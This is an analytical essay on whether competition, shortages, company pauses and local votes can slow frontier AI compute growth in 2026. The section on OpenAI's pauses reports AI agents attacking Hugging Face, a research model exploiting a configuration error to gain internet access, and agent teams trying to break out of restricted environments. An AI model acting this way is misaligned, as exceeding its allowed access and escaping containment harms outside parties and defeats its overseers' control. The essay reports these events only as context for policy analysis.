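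Dafoe attaches conditions to this. Historians who study a single workshop or committee find people with ideas and interests making decisions, while those who study centuries find trends that nobody seems to have chosen. He thinks both can be right, because wars are rare and competition works slowly, so its effects hardly show in daily records. Competition must also be strong enough to matter. An isolated society can develop differently for a long time. Dafoe accepts that military competition has weakened in the modern era, though a warning that an adversary is pulling ahead can still push a government to reform.

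Much of the effect of competition comes through expectations, as executives imagine what a rival would do and act first. This makes the argument hard to check, because a company that builds out of fear of a rival does so whether or not the rival is close behind.

### Rivalry between states

Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, tested a related idea. Governments often protect industries that a new technology would hurt, but they have more reason to override those industries when they fear other states. That fear should be greater when many states have similar power than when a few dominate. Milner and Solstad measured how fast nearly 160 countries took up twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, between 1820 and 2008. They compared this with how unevenly states shared the world's population, military strength, steel production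 and energy use.

When power was more evenly spread by one standard deviation, a typical-sized change, the use of a new technology grew by 5.6 per cent a year instead of 4.26, fast enough to double in about 12 years instead of 16. Shifts in power also helped to predict later changes in adoption, but not the reverse. The link between evenly spread power and adoption was about 20 per cent stronger when the researchers left out televisions and cash machines, which are of little use in a conflict.

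They also looked at Sweden, whose parliament had refused to fund railways for more than 25 years. In the 1840s a nobleman twice got royal permission to build them with private money, but failed both times. The Crimean War broke out in October 1853, and the parliament that met the next month soon agreed to pay for railways. Johan August Gripenstedt, who later became finance minister, compared them to fortifications. People already knew that trains could move troops, so the change came from a new fear of war. By the early 1870s the government was spending almost 15 per cent of its revenue on building railways.

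The statistics are weaker evidence than the number of countries suggests, because every country went through the same slow shifts in world power, and something else that changed at the same time could explain the results. The statistics also describe countries copying technology that others had invented, whereas AI companies are expanding a technology at its frontier. For most of the period, governments did little to stop rivals from buying what they needed. Milner and Solstad think their theory may fit less well where a few states can keep a technology, such as chipmaking machines, to themselves.

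### Two games

Whether rivals could agree to slow down depends on what each would do if it knew the other had slowed. Two simple games illustrate this. In each, two companies choose at the same time whether to race or slow down, and a higher number means a better outcome for the company that receives it.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow | 3 each | 4 each |
| Both race | 2 each | 2 each |
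| One races alone | 4 for the racer | 3 for the racer |
| One slows alone | 0 for the slower company | 0 for the slower company |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Racing earns 4 instead of 3 if the rival slows, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both companies therefore race and get 2, though each would get 3 if both slowed. A promise to slow doesn't change this, because each company gains by breaking it. A penalty of more than 1 for racing would make the promise worth keeping, as long as the rival kept it too.

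In the assurance game, a company would rather slow alongside its rival than win alone, perhaps because it thinks a hurried victory would be dangerous even for the winner. It races only because it doubts the other. If it thinks the rival will slow with probability $p$, it expects $4p$ from slowing and $3p + 2(1-p)$ from racing, so it should slow when

$$4p > 2 + p, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

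The companies need no penalty, only enough evidence to make each more than two-thirds confident in the other.

Playing a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly can also let companies escape it. Suppose they play every year and go back to racing for good as soon as one of them cheats. The cheater gains 1 in the first year and loses 1 in every later year, so a company has nothing to gain overall from cheating if it values next year at least half as much as this one. This assumes that the others notice within a year, and the cheater gains more the longer the cheating stays secret.

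A company's support for a shared limit does not show whether it is in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, because in both games everyone prefers slowing together to racing together. Its support is evidence that it would not race without rivals, since a company that would race anyway should oppose any limit that binds it, even one that binds everybody. To tell the two games apart, we would need to see what a company does when it has good evidence that its rivals have slowed. In an assurance game it slows too, while in a prisoner's dilemma it speeds up, quietly if it has signed an agreement, and resists inspection of its own work while demanding inspection of others'.

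### A model of three racing labs

The economist Li Gan (2026) models this choice in more detail in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model has three AI labs in a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab always uses 5 per cent of its compute for safety research, decides what share to use for making AI more capable, and sells the rest to customers. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them. Safety knowledge builds up with time and makes every later stage less dangerous, so going slowly has a benefit. But a lab that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize worth half the value at stake in the industry.

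Gan asks how much safer one more month of delay must make the world before a lab accepts it. He measures danger as cumulative hazard, roughly the monthly chances of disaster added together. If all three labs waited together, they would lose only a month's interest, so a fall of 0.0025 would be enough. A racing lab requires

$$N r + \kappa (N-1)\pi = 3(0.0025) + 0.075 \times 2 \times 0.5 = 0.0825.$$

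$N$ is the number of labs, $r$ is the monthly interest rate, $\pi$ is the prize's share of the total value, and $\kappa$ is the strength of the contest, meaning how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds of winning. The $N$ in $Nr$ appears because one lab's delay removes only a third of the danger that a delay by all three would remove, but still sets that lab back a whole month. The rest of the formula comes from the contest. A racing lab requires a month of delay to add 33 times as much safety as the three labs would require if they decided jointly.

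| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| One lab slows to the common rule's pace | 0.06%; its rivals 35% | – | 57% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Three labs, but speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

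In the model, when one lab slows down on its own, its rivals slow down somewhat too, and the industry gets 27 per cent of the safety that a common rule would bring. But the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma. If they all promised to follow the common pace, each would gain by speeding up again.

Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord sets no limit on speed, so in the model it does not slow the race. Even if audits led every lab to spend 25 per cent of its compute on safety, the labs would respond by raising their research share to 75 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54 per cent.

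These numbers illustrate an argument and are not estimates for real companies. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their compute on research. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain that level of spending if the danger were so great, but it cannot show that labs are racing because of a prize.

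The labs might instead think the danger is small. When Gan assumes a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, a common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points instead of 69, and the contest explains less of the gap. Below about 12 per cent, the model can explain without any contest why labs spend half their compute on research. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, although he thinks a full-speed takeoff should be riskier than these general estimates suggest. An executive who shares the researchers' view might go just as fast without a rival.

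The model also assumes that installed compute doubles every six months whatever the labs decide. After 69 months under the common rule, they would have almost 3,000 times as much as at the start, nearly all of it serving customers. Gan leaves out the revenue from those customers, so he can't say whether it would cover the cost of the compute. A pact to slow research might not affect construction, or it might reduce it by removing one of the main reasons to build.

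### What the companies say they want

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and that nobody pass a limit without showing adequate safeguards. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). The proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". The Canadian education writer Stephen Downes thought this amounted to having no limits at all (Downes, 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*).

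Earlier that month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the loss (often expressed as "perplexity") of OpenAI's models going back to GPT-3.5. He proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on this measure, with each promising not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

Jared Kaplan, who co-founded Anthropic after his team published the scaling laws in 2020, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) released Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Developers measure loss before they train a model to solve problems and complete tasks, so it misses much of what makes models capable. It is also easy to game, and limiting it would push developers to do more of the later training, which loss does not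 capture.

A limit on loss would restrain compute only indirectly. A developer that had reached the limit would have no use for more compute in that stage of training, but could still use it for later training or to serve customers. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would directly limit the compute that companies use to improve their models. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let a company escape the limit by relabelling its work, but they would exempt much safety work and many services to customers.

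Any of these limits would depend on developers being able to check one another. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures for how the company divides its compute. It says to expect them to change if developers coordinate, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has urged. But Anthropic removed evidence from METR's assessment of its research because the evidence "could accelerate other AI developers". Openness persuades rivals to slow down in an assurance game, but here it could also help them go faster, so each company has a legitimate reason to withhold the information that the others most need to check on it.

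Staff comments to reporters are somewhat better evidence than these public proposals, because staff may lose their jobs for speaking out. On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Anthropic told Axios that it might slow down or hold back.

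The companies' spending, however, suggests that they plan to keep growing. Anthropic was asking for a coordinated slowdown while owing hundreds of billions of dollars for future computing. Momentum would explain this gap between wishes and actions, but it could equally be that the companies want to slow down only if their competitors do too, since neither Altman nor Amodei has offered to stop growing alone. OpenAI did pause some training by itself in 2026, so competition still allows some unilateral delays, at least when a company is worried about its own models.

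### Technologies that people held back

Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, disputes the assumption that people always build profitable technologies. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she lists technologies that societies have slowed or avoided despite their apparent value, including nuclear power, genetically modified food, human cloning and geoengineering. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas surveyed similar cases of restraint in *Paths Untaken* (2022).

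In one of Grace's cases, the people who held back were also rivals. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Scientists were competing for discoveries, but they generally complied until the next year, when a conference at Asilomar, California, replaced the pause with safety rules. The pause lasted only a few months, and a biologist who secretly broke it would have lost much of the reward because the results would have been hard to publish. An AI company, by contrast, can profit from a better model without telling anyone how it made it.

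Japan held back a military technology for much longer. Dafoe uses the case to show the power of competition, but it also shows how much room a society can have to slow down. Japanese armies used firearms widely in the sixteenth century. The Tokugawa government, which took power in the early seventeenth century, brought gunmakers together and paid them not to make guns. Dafoe describes the technology as forgotten, which is probably too strong, since the historian David Howell has shown that farmers kept many guns to drive animals from their crops. But Japan did stop developing firearms for war, and it fell far behind Europe.

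The policy lasted about 200 years because the rulers had defeated their rivals at home and the sea kept foreign ones away. In 1853 the American naval officer Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his guns and promised to return with more ships. After fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could from the West. Competition did take the choice away, as Dafoe argues, but only after two centuries. Until then, no Japanese lord had to show restraint alone, because one government could impose it on all of them.

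Maas's essay *No True Scotland* warns against dismissing pre-industrial cases as irrelevant to modern technology, as determinists may do. Historians disagree about what made the industrial revolution possible, he argues, so nobody can say with confidence which earlier choices were dead ends. That is a good reason to keep considering such cases, but a list of cases where restraint succeeded, old or new, doesn't show how often it fails. Many of the technologies on Grace's list also offered no decisive advantage over a rival.

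A different objection is that "we cannot stop" is convenient for a company to say, because it makes a decision look unavoidable and discourages others from interfering. In the interview, Dafoe acknowledged the criticism that talk of inevitable AI keeps citizens from imagining alternatives. He answered that people who want to change history need to know where they will meet resistance, or they will waste their efforts.

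A company in a prisoner's dilemma is right that stopping alone would achieve little, though it also benefits from saying so. We can test its sincerity by whether it supports a law that binds everyone, with inspectors and penalties. If rivalry is all that keeps it going, it should welcome such a law. Lobbying against one contradicts its claim that it has no choice.

### Chips for China

Governments have already largely decided who can expand AI computing. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and it has revised the rules several times since. The Netherlands had already kept China from buying the most advanced chip-printing machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

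The gap in computing capacity between the United States and China is now large. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. American companies also have more money to spend, so export controls cannot explain the whole gap. But Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

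Export controls have probably changed where AI computing goes more than the total amount. While chips are scarce, American buyers will take the ones that Chinese companies cannot have. The controls have also given China a strong reason to make its own chips, and DeepSeek now runs part of its service on Huawei chips. Restricting a rival's technology is a form of competition, so the controls do not prove that a government would restrain its own companies.

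Differences in computing capacity affect how much of a lead a company or country would lose by slowing down. If computing doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a Chinese site with 7 per cent of the Tennessee site's capacity would need almost two years to match what the Tennessee site has today. The real lead is uncertain, because this compares only two sites and a model's quality doesn't depend on computing alone. But the closest competitors of OpenAI and Anthropic are each other and Google, and all three are American companies. The US government could slow them all at once, and its nearest foreign rival has much less computing than they do.

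## What has slowed AI construction or training so far?

Shortages of power and equipment, decisions by individual companies, and votes in towns and states have all held back some AI construction or training. Each case is a small test of momentum, because we can ask what stopped, for how long, and whether it moved elsewhere. The US government, by contrast, has shown no wish to slow its leading AI companies. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes President Trump telling reporters in September that the country would not be "putting on brakes".

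### Why larger projects take longer

In 2025 Epoch AI predicted that compute scaling would soon slow down because larger projects have longer lead times (the time from planning a new model to releasing it). A developer can rent a few hundred chips within days, but one that needs a million has to wait for someone to build a data centre and perhaps a power station.

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Estimated lead time |
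|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power station | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

As a rule of thumb, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year. This slows growth because nobody knows what a much larger investment will earn, so investors expand in stages and wait to see how each one pays before funding the next. Longer stages slow growth even if nobody has lost faith in scaling.

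At the time, OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. It would take a little over five such increases to reach $1 trillion, so at one a year OpenAI would get there around 2030. But a 2.2-fold increase is about a third of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so by the rule of thumb each one should take about four months longer than the last. The first five would take 12, 16, 20, 24 and 28 months, and the remaining partial increase would take most of another year. The total is about nine years, which gives a date close to Epoch AI's revised date of 2035.

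The slowdown had not appeared by late 2026. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI was spending roughly $13 billion a year on compute in mid-2025. In the third quarter of 2026, the company's total costs were about $23.5 billion. If more than about a third of that went to compute, OpenAI's compute spending was still growing at least 2.2-fold a year. The four largest builders of data centres also increased their capital expenditure by 84 per cent over the year to that quarter. This is an early test, because the second step in the example takes only four months longer than the first, and Epoch AI said the true effect might be smaller.

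Companies have also stopped waiting for results between stages, although the forecast assumed they would wait. Alphabet has reserved suppliers' capacity up to 2032, long before it can know what its 2027 data centres will earn. So far, longer lead times have led companies to commit to purchases earlier, but not to spend less. This could increase momentum, because a company that has to order four years ahead needs longer to stop.

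### Shortages of power and equipment

정 (2026), in *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓*, relays a Financial Times report that at least 47 large American data-centre projects had been delayed, withdrawn or refused by mid-October 2026, mainly because of problems with power, permits and finance. The projects included some sites of Stargate, the data-centre programme of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank.

Oracle warned its partners in New Mexico that electricity for a data centre there might arrive late. Oracle has asked to defer lease and loan payments because of circumstances beyond its control, according to ServerNews' *Oracle может начать платить за ЦОД, которого ещё нет* (2026). It says it still expects to open the site on schedule.

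Electrical equipment is scarce too. GE Vernova, an American maker of gas turbines, expected to end 2025 with orders and reservations for about 80 gigawatts of turbines. Filling them would take more than three years even at the 24 gigawatts a year it planned to reach by 2028. Buyers of large transformers, which change the voltage between the grid and a site, were typically waiting more than two years.

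Waiting for electricity is expensive because chips age quickly. Lee and Greenbaum estimate that a megawatt of the latest Nvidia chips and servers costs about $22 million, and its power supply $2.5 million. If the chips last five years and sit idle for six months without electricity, the developer loses a tenth of their useful life, worth $2.2 million. The developer could pay almost twice as much for a power supply that avoided the delay and still break even.

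Developers have therefore paid to get around the shortage. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, finished its first Colossus data centre in Memphis in 122 days, partly by bringing in portable gas turbines before the grid could supply enough power. Others rent former bitcoin mines for their grid connections. High prices also encourage manufacturers to expand. In September 2025, for example, Hitachi Energy announced a $457 million transformer factory in Virginia.

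These shortages are reverse salients in Hughes's sense, because they attract money for new factories, which will later allow faster growth. A reverse salient that nobody can fix can end growth, as the limits on thermal efficiency did in the case of power plants in the late 1960s. Factories can make more turbines and transformers, so the present shortages seem more likely to slow growth than end it. Manufacturers may still be cautious about expanding, because turbine makers lost many of their orders when an American power-plant boom collapsed in the early 2000s.

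Funding problems could turn some delays into cancellations. Anthropic has a $45 billion agreement with the British cloud company Nscale, and 정 reports that Anthropic may be able to withdraw if Nscale cannot fund a data centre in West Virginia or delivers it late. CoreWeave's shares fell by 23.6 per cent in one week in October, and two companies that develop power or data centres postponed plans to sell shares to the public. Some executives expect only seven to ten of the several hundred specialist cloud companies to survive. The failure of a small builder would not necessarily reduce the total amount built, because the survivors could take over sites that are worth finishing.

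### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has shown twice that a company can stop training at short notice. In July 2026, after rogue OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI halted experiments in which its most advanced models could run code or reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company then spent two weeks without running reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on the newest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and required many experiments with its Astra models to meet stricter security rules before restarting.

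In September another research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. Its November statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, dates this second pause from 20 September to 1 October. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that teams of AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments during the pause. They found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming. The company expects to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge.

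These pauses are evidence against the idea that training has its own momentum. OpenAI complained of "great cost and delays" to its research, but no contract required it to keep a training run going. However, the pauses lasted only weeks, and OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra in September, so we can infer little from them about whether it could withstand a year-long pause.

They also had little effect on how much computing the company used. In August, researchers soon moved other models onto most of the idle chips. The new safeguards also use computing. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers, so the same research requires more chips.

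Construction plans grew during the slowdown. OpenAI said in a newsletter that the slowdown was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products" and announced in the same issue that it had joined a project of about 8 gigawatts in Pike County, Ohio. At Lee and Greenbaum's figure of $40 million a megawatt, filling such a site would cost about $320 billion, shared among several investors over many years. OpenAI evidently saw its safety problem as a reason to delay particular training runs, and did not conclude that it would need less computing.

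OpenAI's closest rival, Anthropic, did not stop either. It said in August that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. That is reasonable if the weaknesses were specific to OpenAI's systems, but it means that the industry slowed by less than OpenAI did.

### Microsoft's cancelled leases

Microsoft is the clearest case of a company reducing its building plans. In February 2025, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled leases for a couple of hundred megawatts of data centres. A month later, they estimated that it had abandoned about two gigawatts of projects in the United States and Europe over six months. Microsoft also postponed a $1 billion development in Licking County, Ohio.

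Many investors took this as a sign that the boom was ending. The analysts attributed it more narrowly to Microsoft's decision not to supply some of the additional computing OpenAI wanted for training. OpenAI turned to Oracle and others instead. According to TD Cowen, Google took over some of the capacity Microsoft had given up abroad, and Meta took over some in the United States.

By October 2025, Microsoft was telling investors that it could not meet demand. Within weeks, its contracts to rent computing from smaller cloud companies had reached about $60 billion. It plans to spend more than twice as much in 2026 as it planned to spend in the year to June 2025.

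So Microsoft could stop at low cost because it mostly gave up unfinished buildings. The total barely changed because other companies wanted the same sites. We would expect this result from rivalry in a growing market, and it would probably have been different if Google and Meta had also been cutting back.

### States and towns

On 14 July 2026 New York became the first American state to impose a moratorium on large data centres. Governor Kathy Hochul halted state permits for up to a year while officials write rules on power, water and pollution. Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026) puts the threshold at 50 megawatts. At the time, projects in the state were waiting for more than 12 gigawatts of grid connections, though that figure includes other large users of electricity, and developers often apply for connections they never use. ABC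 News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026) reports that New York had not attracted the largest data centres even before the moratorium.

Maine nearly became the first state to pause construction of large data centres. Its legislature approved an 18-month pause on new ones above 20 megawatts, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill because lawmakers had refused to exempt a project in Jay, a town that had suffered from the closure of its mill. The state did abolish its tax incentives for data centres. Other towns with few jobs may welcome projects that richer towns reject, which makes it harder for local opposition to reduce the total number built.

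Texas may matter more than either, because it already hosts some of the largest AI sites. The state's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, paused new grid connections for data centres in August (Gioino, 2026, *The midterms didn’t stop the AI buildout. They simply repriced it*).

Most restrictions are local. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by early August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. Most of these pauses are temporary, to give officials time to write rules, and their lengths vary. The Memphis city council rejected an 18-month pause in a tied vote, then passed a 135-day pause. Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its pause to June 2027.

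Voters were much less divided. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) cites a count by the election website Ballotpedia of 47 local measures on data centres that voters had decided in 2026 by 4 November. In 46 of them, voters chose tighter control, either by approving restrictions or by rejecting measures that would have encouraged construction. Many of the votes were in Ohio.

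| Place in Ohio | What voters approved | Share in favour | Project affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunbury | A ban above 25 megawatts | 79% | Amazon had proposed a $2 billion campus |
| Trenton | A ban | 80% | Amazon was already building 250 megawatts |
| Hubbard | A ban | 76% | The mayor called a 300-megawatt proposal dead |
| Perry | Financial guarantees from large developers seeking tax breaks, and noise limits | 87% | – |
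| Grove City | A public vote on any very large project | 55% | – |

Gioino argues that voters wanted to attach conditions to construction rather than stop it, since most of the bans allow smaller data centres. But a 25-megawatt limit allows only about 7,000 of the latest Nvidia chips. That is enough to serve many customers but far too few for a frontier training run, so the limits effectively ban data centres built for that purpose.

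### How much capacity is affected?

The capacity that governments and voters have blocked so far seems small compared with what companies are planning. Hubbard's 300 megawatts is less than 4 per cent of the capacity of one Ohio project that OpenAI joined in August. Boise, Idaho, passed a moratorium a week after the elections, but Greenwood reports that nobody had applied to build a very large data centre there.

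The research service Heatmap Pro counted 25 American data centres that developers cancelled in 2025 after local opposition. Together they would have needed at least 4.7 gigawatts of electricity. Heatmap Pro was tracking about 770 planned data centres, so the cancellations equalled roughly 3 per cent of that total. The share of serious projects cancelled was probably higher, because developers announce many projects that they never build.

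The same 4.7 gigawatts of cancellations looks larger when compared with a year's construction. Nine companies expect to spend $957 billion in 2026, which would pay for about 24 gigawatts if it all went to new sites at $40 million a megawatt. Losing a fifth of that would noticeably slow growth unless developers replaced the cancelled projects.

There is little direct evidence yet of how much blocked construction companies replace elsewhere. After the November votes, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company would press ahead with its American expansion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Press Ahead With Data-Center Expansion Despite Midterm Sweep* (2026). *US election backlash reshapes AI data center expansion strategies* (Hess, 2026) reports that Nvidia is turning towards refitting small existing facilities. Both companies were adapting to the opposition, but neither response shows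 that a particular blocked project has restarted elsewhere. After China banned bitcoin mining, global mining recovered in about six months, partly because miners could ship their machines abroad. But a data centre needs a new site, permits and a grid connection, so a project that a town blocked in November might not reappear until 2028.

Whether another site can replace a blocked one also depends on which input is scarcest. A refused permit frees scarce chips for use elsewhere, but if buildings with power are also scarce, there may be nowhere to run them. Late deliveries of capacity have already held back Microsoft's spending, and Oracle was waiting for electricity in New Mexico. If power and sites remain scarcer than chips, local refusals will reduce total computing capacity more than they would have a few years ago.

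### Paying for permission

Two days after the elections, OpenAI published a National Community Compact. It promised to pay for the electricity and grid equipment of the campuses it owns and operates, and to provide financial guarantees before major spending begins, so that other customers do not pay if it delays or cancels a project. The company told Gioino it had already been making such promises at individual sites. It will also stop asking public officials to sign non-disclosure agreements about future sites.

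Developers can easily afford a more expensive power supply. By Lee and Greenbaum's figures, doubling its cost would add only about 6 per cent to the cost of a new site. Months of hearings and lawsuits could cost more.

The guarantees address a problem the electricity industry has had before, when customers and taxpayers paid for most of the reactors that American utilities abandoned. But the guarantees also make it more expensive for a developer to cancel a project. In the earlier example of a half-built $10 billion data centre, a guarantee that adds $500 million to the cost of cancelling would lower the earnings needed to justify finishing from $3 billion to $2.5 billion. A sensible developer will therefore start fewer doubtful projects, but also abandon fewer of those it has started.

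### The lawsuit against frontier development

On 12 November 2026, nonprofit groups including Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy organisation, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The groups want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

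The case was three weeks old in early December. To win, the plaintiffs will have to persuade a judge that a law about business practices can justify stopping a whole line of research, and they seem unlikely to succeed. If they did, the order would bind five competitors at once, unlike OpenAI's pauses, which applied only to itself. Construction might continue even then, because the companies could use their data centres to serve customers with the models they already have.

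### Minor obstacles or early contestation?

One reading is that these obstacles are too weak or too local to matter. The training pauses lasted weeks, rivals took the buildings Microsoft gave up, several of the moratoria cover places where nobody was planning a large data centre, and spending kept rising quickly. On this reading, the opposition affects where companies build and what they pay their neighbours, but has little effect on how much they build.

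AI computing may instead have entered the contestation that Sovacool and colleagues describe, in which outsiders challenge the people who control a mature system. Local opposition spread quickly to most states, and politicians of both parties responded to it. Aton points out that companies now face hundreds of local governments with different rules, each of which adds time and expense. In early twentieth-century London, small local territories kept power stations small and electricity prices high for decades, even though nobody banned electricity.

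An important weakness of the comparison with London is that a company that wanted to supply Londoners had to build near them, whereas an AI company can train a model in any county or country that has power. Scattered refusals would constrain it only if they became common enough to leave few good sites. Texas and Ohio, where developers want to build, therefore deserve more attention than New York or Boise.

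The history of American electricity also suggests that opposition rarely ends growth by itself. Higher prices had curbed consumption before outsiders took much control away from the utilities. Delays and safety rules did the most damage to nuclear projects after weaker demand had made them doubtful investments.

The figures for 2026 fit the first reading better. But these obstacles all arose while customers were waiting for computing capacity, which gave developers a strong reason to find another site or pay more for power. If demand weakened, a year's delay or a requirement to provide a guarantee could lead them to abandon a project.
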